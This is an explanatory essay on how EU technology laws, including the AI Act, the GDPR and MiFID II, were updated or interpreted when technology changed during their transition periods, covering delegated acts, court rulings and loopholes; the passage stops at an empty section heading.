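# How technology regulations fared when the technology changed during their transition period

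## Transition periods and the ways a law can be updated without rewriting it

A transition period is the time between making a law and requiring people to comply with it. In technology law it often lasts two or three years, sometimes longer. Products keep changing during that time, so when the duties begin, companies may be selling products that the drafters had never seen, and the law's definitions, lists and thresholds may fit them badly.

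Legislators know this, and many of their laws include a way to update the text without repeating the whole legislative process. A law may let the executive add an entry to a list, for example, or leave technical detail to standards that engineers can revise. The European Union (EU) uses such methods often and keeps records of them, so most of the vocabulary below comes from EU law.

### Entry into force, application and grandfathering

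A law enters into force on the day it becomes part of the legal order. Its duties begin to bind on its date of application, which can come years later. On the original timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024), the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) from 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside certain regulated products a year later. The EU has since moved some of these dates.

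The transition period runs from a law's entry into force to its date of application, plus any later grace period for products already on the market. A grandfathering clause keeps products placed on the market before a set date under the old rules, usually for as long as nobody changes them significantly. For example, the European Union's AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies to most high-risk AI systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the high-risk rules begin to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Grandfathering spares companies the cost of rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the set date.

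Transition periods give companies time to redesign products, test them and write the documentation. They also give standards bodies time to turn a general duty, such as a duty to make a system robust, into something an engineer can measure, and give governments time to appoint authorities and approve the organisations that will check products. Companies can't control whether standards bodies and governments finish on time. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment says that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. When that happens, a legislature can let the duties start without the standards, or it can postpone the duties, which gives the technology more time to change.

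### Update lag, and rules that no longer fit

Suppose a legislature adopts a law in 2020 to protect pedestrians from delivery robots. From 1 January 2024, any robot heavier than 30 kilograms will need a safety certificate, because in 2020 only heavy robots hurt people. On 1 March 2022, a company starts selling a 12-kilogram robot that travels as fast as a moped. It can break a leg, but it will not need a certificate. This is under-inclusion, where a rule misses something that its purpose would cover. In the same year, hospitals begin to use padded 50-kilogram robotic trolleys that move slowly and stop when touched. They will need a certificate although they endanger almost nobody, which is over-inclusion. Both errors occur because the law uses a weight threshold and weight is no longer a good measure of danger.

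Suppose the lawmakers replace the weight limit with a limit on impact energy, adopting the change in June 2025 and applying it from 1 January 2026. The update lag is the time from the public appearance of a change in technology to the day an amended rule that addresses it applies. For the fast robot, that is three years and ten months. The first 22 of those months fell within the transition period, when no robot needed a certificate. Pedestrians would have lost nothing if the lawmakers had amended the text during those months, which makes a transition period the least harmful time to correct a law.

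One weakness of the measure is that the lag can shift by years depending on whether a technology is dated from a research paper, a first product or mass sales.

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the problem of law lagging behind technology its common name, the pacing problem, in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that it arises because legal frameworks tend to assume that society and technology are static, and because the institutions that could revise them (legislatures, agencies, courts) have become slower at doing so while technology has sped up. A two-year lag does little damage in a field where products last a decade, but a great deal where they change every few months. The European Parliament (2026), in a resolution on the quality of lawmaking, likewise took "the faster pace of technological, societal and environmental developments" as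 a premise. Plenty of law never falls behind, though. The ordinary rules on negligence covered cars, and then drones, with no amendment. The pacing problem is worst for laws that describe a technology in detail, which are often the laws that companies find easiest to follow.

The Collingridge dilemma is older and makes a different point. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society could control it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Lawmakers who hurry to keep pace with a technology before they understand it may therefore fix the wrong category in place for years. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse when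 they turn out to be mistaken. A power to amend an annex is an attempt to make part of a law reversible in this way.

### How the Commission makes a delegated act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of ministers from member states' governments normally adopt them together. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) allows these two legislators to empower the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The European Commission (2009) took "amend" to cover changes to a law's articles and to any annex that legally forms part of it. Annexes tend to contain the lists, tables and thresholds that go out of date fastest.

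The original law must give the Commission the power to update it and define that power's objectives, content, scope and duration, so a power to amend one annex does not let the Commission amend another. Parliament, Council and Commission settled most of the working details in April 2016, in a Common Understanding that appears in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016). Its model clauses offer a power with no time limit, a power for a fixed number of years that renews automatically unless Parliament or Council objects, and a power that expires after a fixed period. They also let either Parliament or Council revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force stay valid.

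When the Commission decides to use its power, it writes a draft and consults experts chosen by the member states. It has to send them the draft in good time and tell them what it concludes from the discussion. If it then changes the substance, the experts must have a chance to react again. Parliament and Council receive the same papers at the same time and may send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission also normally posts the draft on its website, where anyone can comment for four weeks.

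Next the Commission formally adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and Council. Adoption opens an objection period but does not make the act law. Under the Common Understanding, this period should last at least two months, and either institution can extend it by two more. The AI Act sets both the initial period and the extension at three months. The period starts only when Parliament and Council have received every official language version. Ordinarily the Commission may not send delegated acts between 22 December and 6 January or between 15 July and 20 August, so a text that is ready in the middle of July has to wait five weeks.

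Either Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, currently 361 of 720, regardless of how many vote. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is a weighted majority of governments. Neither can amend the text, so they must accept the whole act or send the Commission back to start again. If both say early that they will not object, the act can be published in the Official Journal immediately. Otherwise, publication waits until the objection period ends. The act then enters into force on the date it specifies, or on the twentieth day after publication if it specifies none, and it may include its own transition period for companies.

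The table shows how quickly this process could go. Only the objection period has a length fixed in law. The four-week comment period is the Commission's normal practice, and the other figures are estimates for a short, uncontroversial act that meets no delays.

| Step | Typical EU law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and expert consultation | 2 months | 2 months |
| Public feedback | 1 month | 1 month |
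| Revision, translation, adoption | 1 month | 1 month |
| Objection period | 2 months | 3 months |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 month | 1 month |
| Shortest realistic total | about 7 months | about 8 months |
| Total if Parliament or Council extends | about 9 months | about 11 months |

Those months begin when the Commission decides to act. Before that, someone has to notice that the technology has changed and persuade officials that it matters. If the new rule then gives companies a year to adapt, even a very quick delegated act leaves an update lag of more than a year and a half.

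In an emergency, the Commission can use an urgency procedure to adopt a delegated act that enters into force at once. The act stays in force unless Parliament or Council objects, in which case the Commission must repeal it immediately. The Common Understanding reserves this procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to security or health. The original law has to name those cases in advance, so the procedure is not available for emergencies the legislature did not foresee. The AI Act's article on delegated acts contains no urgency procedure.

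### The limit to "non-essential elements"

The Commission may not use a delegated act to change the essential elements of a law. Judges decide which elements are essential, as the Court of Justice of the EU did in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), case C-355/10. The case did not concern technology, and it arose under an older procedure that delegated acts have largely replaced, but the same limit applied.

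The Schengen Borders Code, a 2006 regulation on crossing the EU's borders, allowed additional measures on border surveillance as long as they affected only its non-essential elements. In April 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols under Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. A second part, titled "guidelines", covered rescue at sea and where the patrols should put people ashore. Parliament did not veto the measure when it had the chance, but challenged it in court instead.

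The Council and the Commission argued that the legislature itself decides what counts as essential. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, holding that this must rest on objective factors that judges can review. It found that giving enforcement powers to border guards meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. Those powers could also interfere with fundamental rights and with the sovereignty of the states whose flags the ships flew. The part of the text called "guidelines" was still binding, because every patrol had to follow an operational plan that included them. The Court annulled the whole decision in September 2012 but left its effects in place until new rules could replace it. Parliament and Council adopted those rules as a full regulation in May 2014.

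The Commission can probably use a delegated act to raise a numerical threshold because hardware has become faster, provided the original law says what the threshold is for. It almost certainly cannot use one to decide for the first time whether the police may use a new kind of surveillance. The more surprising a change in technology is, the more likely it is to raise an unsettled political question, and the less likely it is that the Commission can answer that question by delegated act.

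### How often Parliament and Council object

Parliament and the Council very seldom used their vetoes between 2006 and 2016. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) counted every veto in that period, under both the older procedure and the one for delegated acts. Parliament had blocked 13 measures, five of them delegated acts, which came to less than 0.8% of the files it received. The Council had blocked 14, of which two were delegated acts, or 0.2%.

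The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, its activity report for the 2019–2024 term, gives more recent figures. Parliament received 166 delegated acts in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the 2014–2019 term and 901 in the 2019–2024 term. Across the three terms, it objected to 16, just under 1%. Parliament and Council completed 415 ordinary laws in the 2019–2024 term, fewer than half as many as the delegated acts Parliament received.

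Kaeding and Stack doubt that the veto is an empty threat. They reason from the United States, where Congress held a similar power for nearly 50 years and rarely used it. They argue that assembling a majority against a technical measure takes a lot of effort, and that an executive that dislikes public defeats will give way in private beforehand. That is plausible, but they did not observe the private bargaining. Vetoes are probably also rare partly because some contentious subjects never reach the Commission. The European Parliament describes negotiations in which the legislators could not agree on what power to give the Commission, so they gave it none and wrote the detail into the law itself. When that detail goes out of date, only a new law can change it.

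The same report gives average durations for ordinary laws but not for delegated acts. It does show that Parliament cleared 36 delegated acts early during the term, partly because of crises such as the pandemic and partly because the Commission had adopted many acts late and needed them quickly. Because vetoes are so rare, the objection period is mostly a fixed wait, and the avoidable delay seems to occur earlier, inside the Commission.

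### The other instruments

The Commission also adopts implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law, such as a common form or a testing method, without changing the law's text. Committees of member states' representatives, chaired by a Commission official, give opinions on the drafts (European Commission, 2024). Unlike with delegated acts, Parliament has no veto. In its 2019–2024 term, it passed 50 resolutions objecting that the Commission had exceeded its implementing powers, none of which were binding. Parliament therefore tends to push for delegated acts and the Council for implementing acts, and the two repeatedly argue about which to use.

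EU financial law also uses regulatory technical standards, a type of delegated act. One of the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance or securities markets drafts the detailed rules, and the Commission adopts them. Having specialists write the rules helps with accuracy, but their drafting and consultation add a stage to the timetable.

European standards bodies, which are private organisations made up largely of engineers from industry, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirement until someone shows otherwise. The technical content can therefore be updated without amending the law. This arrangement also makes the date of application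 depend on committees that no legislature controls.

Guidelines are the quickest tool because the Commission can publish them without asking Parliament or the Council. They can explain how an old category applies to a new product, but they cannot enlarge the category, and a court may read the law differently.

Many laws also contain a review clause, which obliges the Commission to report by a set date on whether the law needs changing. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found provisions for review, evaluation, monitoring or reporting in three quarters of the ordinary laws from the second half of the 2019–2024 term. The AI Act's clause, on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires a yearly review of whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need amending. To change the text after a review, the Commission must use a delegated power or propose a new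 law.

The remaining option is full legislative amendment, which can change any part of a law, including its essential elements. The European Parliament puts the average time from the Commission's proposal to signature at 20 months in the 2019–2024 term, or 24 months without the files that went through its urgent procedure. Neither figure includes the Commission's preparation of the proposal or the transition period afterwards. A quick delegated act takes seven or eight months, but the urgent files, most of which dealt with Brexit and the pandemic, took 1.7 months on average, less than the shortest objection period for an ordinary delegated act. Parliament and Council can rewrite a law in weeks when they agree that they must, and most of the usual two years goes on reaching agreement.

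## Broad definitions: the GDPR

Legislators can try to write a law that will not need updating, instead of planning to update it. A technology-neutral rule defines what it covers by function or effect, without naming a technique. For example, a limit on motorcycle noise, measured in decibels at the roadside, applied to electric motorcycles as soon as they appeared, while a duty to fit a certain kind of silencer makes no sense for them.

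The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, is the best-known attempt to use broad definitions for a whole field. It entered into force on 24 May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. In late 2026 it still used the definition of personal data that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2016.

### Neutral rules and vague rules

A technology-neutral rule can be precise. The decibel limit covers any engine and sets manufacturers an exact target, whereas a duty to fit "an adequate silencer" names a technology without specifying how quiet the engine must be. But neutral rules tend to be vague, because drafters who want to cover techniques that do not yet exist have to use abstract words.

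In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, the Dutch legal scholar Koops (2006) argued that legislation should be abstract enough to outlast particular technologies but specific enough to give people adequate legal certainty. In Koops's view, the balance depends on the goal of the law, how unstable the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. Koops favoured mixing abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically, which means someone has to keep the concrete rules up to date.

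Supporters of technology neutrality have different aims. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, noted that they use the term in several divergent senses. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, distinguishes the aim of making a law last from the aim of leaving room for innovation, and points out that the two have opposing motives. People who want a law to last want it to cover new products, while people who want room for innovation usually want it to leave new products alone. The GDPR's drafters wanted the law to cover new products. A recital in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), a working draft of the GDPR, warned that protection which depended on the techniques used would create "a serious risk of circumvention".

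Technology-neutral rules can be hard for small companies to follow. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, observe that a firm can easily follow a rule to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard. Some neutral rules therefore give examples of technologies that would comply.

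The American legal scholar Paul Ohm made a more political objection in a 2010 article on surveillance law. A statute that names a technique goes out of date, which Ohm considered an advantage because the legislature then has to reconsider the subject. A technology-neutral surveillance statute extends police powers to each new technique without debate. Data protection law mostly protects individuals, so its automatic expansion is less dangerous to them. But Ohm's point about debate still applies, since no legislature decided, for example, that a right to have data erased should apply to a system designed to prevent erasure.

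### Twenty-six powers, then two

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, including the technology available at the time. Part of the law therefore adapts to new technology without any official action. A set of records that was anonymous in 2018 can become personal data once better software makes it easy to work out whose records they are.

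The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 08/2012 providing further input on the data protection reform discussions* (2012) noted that the proposed definition did not fundamentally change the one in a 1995 directive. The Working Party, which brought together the national data protection authorities, wanted to keep the definition broad to "future-proof the Regulation". It argued that if the definition led to disproportionate results, legislators should adjust the duties and exceptions rather than the definition.

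The Commission intended to rely on more than the definition. Its proposal of 25 January 2012 contained 26 powers to adopt delegated acts and 22 to adopt implementing acts, according to *Data protection package*, a Council of the EU progress report from December 2012.

CEP's *General Data Protection Regulation*, an overview by a German think tank, lists what the Commission could have specified through delegated acts: when companies may build profiles of users, what the right to be forgotten requires, how to design products with data protection in mind, and how high fines should be. The Commission told member states that these powers would keep the regulation from being too prescriptive and leave it open to future technology.

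A clear majority of member states opposed these powers. They objected that the regulation would leave too much unsettled when it was adopted, and they doubted that all the powers concerned non-essential elements, citing the Court of Justice's ruling three months earlier on sea patrols. The Working Party wanted the Commission to have powers only where it could show a need for them, not "just in case". That test is hard to meet for a power meant to deal with new technology, because the Commission cannot show a need that has not arisen yet.

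The Commission also weakened its own case by conceding that the regulation could work without the powers, which it called a last resort. It suggested that a new European Data Protection Board (EDPB) could issue guidelines instead. The Board, made up of the national authorities, replaced the Working Party in 2018.

Two delegated powers survived. Article 92 gives them to the Commission for an indeterminate time from 24 May 2016, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. One power, in Article 12(8), covers standardised icons that would show people at a glance what a company does with their data. The other, in Article 43(8), covers requirements for certification schemes. Linkomies reported in *GDPR data protection icons could enhance transparency* that the Commission had taken no steps on the icons. The Commission appears never to have adopted a delegated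 act under either power. It has used its implementing powers, for instance to approve transfers of data to other countries, but those decisions mostly respond to foreign law.

The other 24 powers would not necessarily have gone unused too. Icons and certification are marginal subjects, and there would have been much more pressure to use a power over profiling.

### How courts and regulators kept the scope current

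While the GDPR was being negotiated, member states disagreed over whether an IP address counts as personal data. Many internet providers give a customer a new address for each connection, so a website that logs the address cannot identify the visitor on its own. The Working Party had argued since 2007 that such addresses should often count. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German federal government for storing visitors' addresses in its websites' logs, and the Court of Justice decided the case in October 2016, five months into the GDPR's transition period.

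The Court held that an IP address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means, reasonably likely to be used, of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. German law offered such means after a cyberattack. The address would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification or if identifying the visitor took disproportionate effort. In *Breyer*, the Court interpreted the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept the same test, so companies knew how to interpret the test 19 months before they had to comply with the GDPR.

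Advertising auctions were a larger problem. When someone opens a web page, the site can send a description of the visitor to many advertisers, who bid within milliseconds to show an advertisement. Google opened an exchange for these auctions in September 2009, more than two years before the Commission proposed the GDPR. Campaigners complained to regulators in September 2018, and in 2022 the Belgian authority ruled against IAB Europe, the trade association behind a widely used system for recording consent. IAB Europe argued that the code recording a user's choices did not identify anyone. In March 2024, with the auctions still running, the Court of Justice held that the code is personal data where the association can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an internet address.

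The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In a case the Court decided in December 2023, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The reasoning does not depend on how SCHUFA calculates the score, so it applies equally to an old statistical formula and to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data.

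Blockchains fit the GDPR less well. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers store and nobody can easily alter, while the GDPR gives people rights to have their data corrected and erased. The GDPR also assumes that a "controller" decides how data are used, but a public blockchain may have thousands of participants and no one in charge. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, started in January 2009. The French authority published initial guidance in September 2018, but the EDPB did not consult on draft guidelines until April 2025. Under the draft, organisations should avoid storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and they cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse.

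Large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing, got the fastest response. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people, had no evident legal basis for collecting their data for training and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced inaccurate statements about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age declaration. The authority could act quickly because it only had to apply an existing law, but its order settled little about whether the training had been lawful.

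In December 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and personal data. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Companies may be able to rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training if they need the data and the effects on individuals do not outweigh those interests. Regulators must judge each case separately.

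| Question | Public since | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing internet addresses | 2007 (regulators' opinion) | *Breyer*, October 2016 | 9 years |
| Advertising auctions | September 2009 | IAB Europe ruling, March 2024 | 14½ years |
| Blockchains | January 2009 | EDPB draft guidelines, April 2025 | 16 years |
| ChatGPT in Italy | November 2022 | Italian order, March 2023 | 4 months |
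| Training of AI models | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | EDPB opinion, December 2024 | 2 years |

These intervals measure how long companies and individuals waited for an authoritative reading of a law that already covered them, or soon would. They are not strictly update lags, because no one amended the rule. The starting dates also favor critics of the GDPR by making the waits look longer. Bitcoin, for example, had few users in 2009, and nobody could have expected guidance on it then.

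### Does the GDPR deserve its reputation?

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) credits the regulation's "technology-neutral, innovation-friendly approach" with reducing red tape and earning consumers' trust. The record supports a favourable view of the regulation's scope, since it covered all the technologies above without needing a new definition for any of them.

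The law's requirements for them were much less clear. *Second report on the application of the GDPR* (Mildebrath and Faucheux, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists divergent national interpretations among the continuing problems. For example, in July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so a person's rights of access and erasure could not apply to the model itself. Five months later the EDPB said that this depends on the model. In June 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request. It went ahead in May 2025 after a court in Cologne declined to stop it. Its legal basis throughout was the same broadly worded "legitimate interests" clause.

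Neutral drafting does not explain all of this. Dozens of national and regional authorities enforce the GDPR, and they would probably disagree about a more specific law too. In the advertising cases, slow enforcement did more harm than unclear wording. The criticism of neutral drafting is strongest for duties that assume an editable database. The right to correction is worded as neutrally as the definition of personal data, but its drafters had records in mind. Correcting an entry in a customer file is simple, but a developer may have no reliable way to correct one fact about one person inside a language model.

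A broad definition can also cover too much. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection could become "the law of everything", because with enough sensors and analysis almost any information can relate to an identifiable person. Weather readings might count as personal data if a city used them to predict and influence how people behave on a particular street. Intensive duties designed for customer files would then apply to nearly all information, and nobody could fulfil them all.

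The Court of Justice limited that risk in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. In 2019 it passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the agency could trace. The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the commenters. The agency could identify them, so it should have told them in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments. The case arose under the parallel law for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data, and the ruling came six years after the transfer.

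### The ePrivacy Regulation, which never arrived

The GDPR was supposed to have a companion law. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications and contains the rule behind cookie banners. But its confidentiality duties applied to services that mainly carry signals, such as telephone networks, and did not cover internet messaging apps. WhatsApp appeared in 2009, and within a few years such apps had replaced much of text messaging.

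In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that would cover them and apply from 25 May 2018, alongside the GDPR. By the middle of 2017, Council delegations already considered that date unrealistic, as HSF Kramer's *Council of the EU publishes progress report on draft EU ePrivacy Regulation* (2017) recorded. The Council did not agree a position until February 2021. Its negotiations with Parliament then stalled, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

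In the meantime, a new telecommunications code had changed the definition of a communications service. The directive used that definition, so its confidentiality duties applied to messaging apps from December 2020, after an update lag of more than eleven years. The change also made it unclear whether providers could legally scan messages voluntarily for images of child abuse, and legislators had to pass a temporary exemption in 2021.

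The GDPR avoided this failure because its broad definition of personal data covered a message whichever kind of company carried it. The ePrivacy Regulation, however, failed because governments and companies disagreed about online tracking and police access to communications data, and a neutral definition would not have resolved those disagreements.

### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

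On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several data laws. (A separate omnibus on AI has already become law.) *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the proposal as a package to cut companies' compliance costs. It would reduce the number of cookie banners, which was part of the abandoned ePrivacy reform, and change the GDPR's definition of personal data for the first time.

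Under the Commission's draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. This resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The information would not become personal data for that organisation just because a later recipient might identify the person. The draft would also let the Commission adopt implementing acts on when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations. Member states had resisted powers of this general kind in 2012.

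The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Member states had opposed the change since February 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they postponed a vote planned for 29 June because they disagreed about the package. On 21 October they agreed a position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation.

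The Council was more willing to change the duties. Its position includes provisions and safeguards for using personal data, including sensitive data, to train AI models. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), criticises the result as a weakening of privacy. The Council's approach follows the Working Party's 2012 recommendation to leave the definition alone and adjust the provisions that depend on it.

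As of 22 October 2026, Parliament had not settled its position, so negotiations with the Council could not begin. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site. New rules on AI training are therefore very unlikely to apply before 2027, more than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

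## Detailed technical standards: MiFID II

While member states were removing most of the Commission's delegated powers from the draft GDPR, Parliament and the Council were finishing a securities trading law that relied on such powers throughout. The law consists of a directive, MiFID II (the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive), and a regulation, MiFIR. Both date from 15 May 2014 and entered into force on 2 July 2014, which left officials two and a half years to write the details before firms had to comply.

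### Three layers of rules

EU financial law has several layers, with framework texts such as MiFID II and MiFIR at the top. Below them are the Commission's delegated acts, including regulatory technical standards. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts these standards for securities markets, and it numbered its main set for MiFID II from 1 to 28. The lowest layer consists of ESMA's own guidelines, opinions and answers to questions.

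The rules on high-frequency trading, in which computers send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, show how MiFID II puts general definitions and numerical thresholds in different layers of law. The directive describes the practice by its features, one of which is a high rate of messages to the market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), the European Commission's main delegated act under MiFID II, sets that rate at an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument, or four across all the instruments on a trading venue. If ordinary investors' software ever became that fast, the Commission could raise the threshold without changing the directive.

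### What the legislators wanted to control

On a stock exchange, traders can normally see the offers to buy and sell before a trade takes place. The industry calls this "lit" trading, and trading without this information "dark". A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares has a good reason to hide its order, because other traders would lower their bids if they saw it. But dark venues usually copy their prices from lit ones. If too much trading moves to dark venues, the public price depends on fewer orders, which harms everyone who relies on it.

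MiFIR capped some kinds of dark trading, required investment firms to trade most shares on regulated venues or with supervised dealers, and extended transparency rules from shares to bonds and derivatives. MiFID II added duties for firms that trade by algorithm, such as keeping controls to stop a faulty program from disrupting the market.

### The one-year delay

Firms were supposed to comply from 3 January 2017. On 2 October 2015 ESMA told the Commission that a delay was unavoidable, according to EUbusiness. ESMA had to collect data from 300 trading venues on 15 million financial instruments, WatersTechnology's *European Commission Confirms One Year MiFID II Delay* reported, and neither the authorities nor firms would have the necessary systems in time.

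The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* (2016) moved the date of application to 3 January 2018. According to its recitals, ESMA and the national authorities had to build most of the new database from scratch. Without the data, nobody could determine exactly which instruments the law covered, or which of them traded often enough for the full transparency rules. ESMA expected to finish the database by January 2018, but only if the technical standards were final by June 2016, because programmers could not build to specifications that might still change.

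The detailed rules were late too. The Commission adopted its main delegated act in April 2016, but it did not appear in the Official Journal until 31 March 2017, almost three months after the original date of application. In 2014 the legislators had left the details for later, but allowed too little time for officials to write them and for companies to then build what they required.

Parliament and the Council adopted the postponement less than nine months after ESMA's warning. They also used it to change the law's substance, such as by widening an exemption for non-financial companies that trade to reduce their commercial risks. In the debate (European Parliament, 2016), one member complained that the finance lobby, with support from Conservative members and the Council, had tried to use the delay to revisit the law's content.

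### Brokers plan a way around the rules

A systematic internaliser is an investment firm that regularly trades with its clients on its own account, outside a trading venue. Like a currency kiosk at an airport, it sells from its own stock and loses money if the price falls before it sells. A trading venue brings many buyers and sellers together and is not normally a party to the trade.

Before MiFID II, several large brokers ran crossing networks, which privately matched their clients' orders with one another. MiFID II required brokers that did this to get authorisation as trading venues. Some brokers appeared to be planning to register as systematic internalisers instead and to link their systems to high-frequency trading firms. When a client wanted to sell, the broker would buy the shares and in the same instant resell them to one of these firms. The broker would formally have traded on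 its own account, but it would have taken no risk and would in effect have matched a buyer with a seller.

ESMA raised the concern in advice to the Commission in December 2016, according to Funds Europe (2017). In a letter dated 1 February 2017, which ESMA (2017) published on 14 February, its chair, Steven Maijoor, asked the Commission to consider closing the loophole. Parliament's negotiators for MiFID II sent the Commission a similar letter ten days later, as the law firm Orrick reported.

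Article 4(2) of MiFID II allows the Commission to specify technical elements of the directive's definitions and to adjust them to market and technological developments. The Commission used this power on 28 August 2017 to adopt *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2294*. Under its main provision, which is one sentence long, a firm is not dealing on its own account if it joins matching arrangements with companies outside its group that have "the objective or consequence" of riskless back-to-back trades outside a trading venue. The recitals cite electronic networks and high-frequency trading as the cause of the problem, but the rule mentions neither, so brokers could not escape it by changing the technology.

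The European Commission (2017) maintained in its explanatory memorandum that the amendment "merely clarifies" the definition and so needed no impact assessment. MFA (2017), a trade association for hedge funds and other investment managers, welcomed the draft because fewer firms would qualify under its narrower definition. MFA's description seems more accurate, since the amendment ruled out a business that some brokers thought the old text allowed. But the Commission had reason to prefer the word "clarifies", because it had power over only technical elements.

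During the usual public comment period, which ended on 18 July 2017, some firms pointed out that banking groups routinely move risk between subsidiaries, and the Commission changed the text to allow this. The act appeared in the Official Journal on 13 December and entered into force the next day, closing the loophole less than three weeks before MiFID II began to apply. The update lag, counted from ESMA's public warning, was under eleven months.

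Partly by luck, the Commission had time to act before MiFID II applied. It had this time only because the authorities' databases were late, which delayed the start date. If MiFID II had applied in January 2017 as planned, the brokers could have run their networks for most of a year before the amendment arrived.

### The double volume cap

The cap on dark trading was harder to correct. MiFIR allows trading venues several waivers from pre-trade transparency, and *Article 5 Volume Cap Mechanism* (2014) limited two of them. The reference price waiver covers systems that copy their price from a lit market, usually the midpoint between the best bid and offer. The negotiated trade waiver covers deals that two parties arrange privately near the current market price. The cap counted these deals only in shares that trade often.

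Each month ESMA added up the trading in each share over the previous 12 months. If dark trading under the two waivers on one venue exceeded 4% of all trading in that share on EU venues, the venue had to stop using the waivers for that share for six months. If the total across all venues exceeded 8%, every EU venue had to stop using them for that share for six months.

Suppose investors trade €10 billion of a company's shares on EU venues in a year, and three venues offer dark trading in them. At the first calculation, venue A is over its 4% limit and has to stop dark trading in the shares. Dark trading in them is growing, and orders that would have gone to A now go to B and C. A month later, the 12-month window drops its oldest month and adds a busier one.

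| Venue | Dark trading, first calculation | Share of total | Dark trading, a month later | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €430 million | 4.3% | €410 million | 4.1% |
| B | €250 million | 2.5% | €295 million | 2.95% |
| C | €90 million | 0.9% | €115 million | 1.15% |
| All venues | €770 million | 7.7% | €820 million | 8.2% |

The total is now above 8%, so B and C must also stop, and A's six months start again. All three can still offer the share in other ways. Block trades, which have their own waiver because of their size, did not count towards the cap. Neither did periodic auctions, which run on trading venues without using either of the capped waivers, or trades with systematic internalisers, which take place outside venues.

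### Where the trading went

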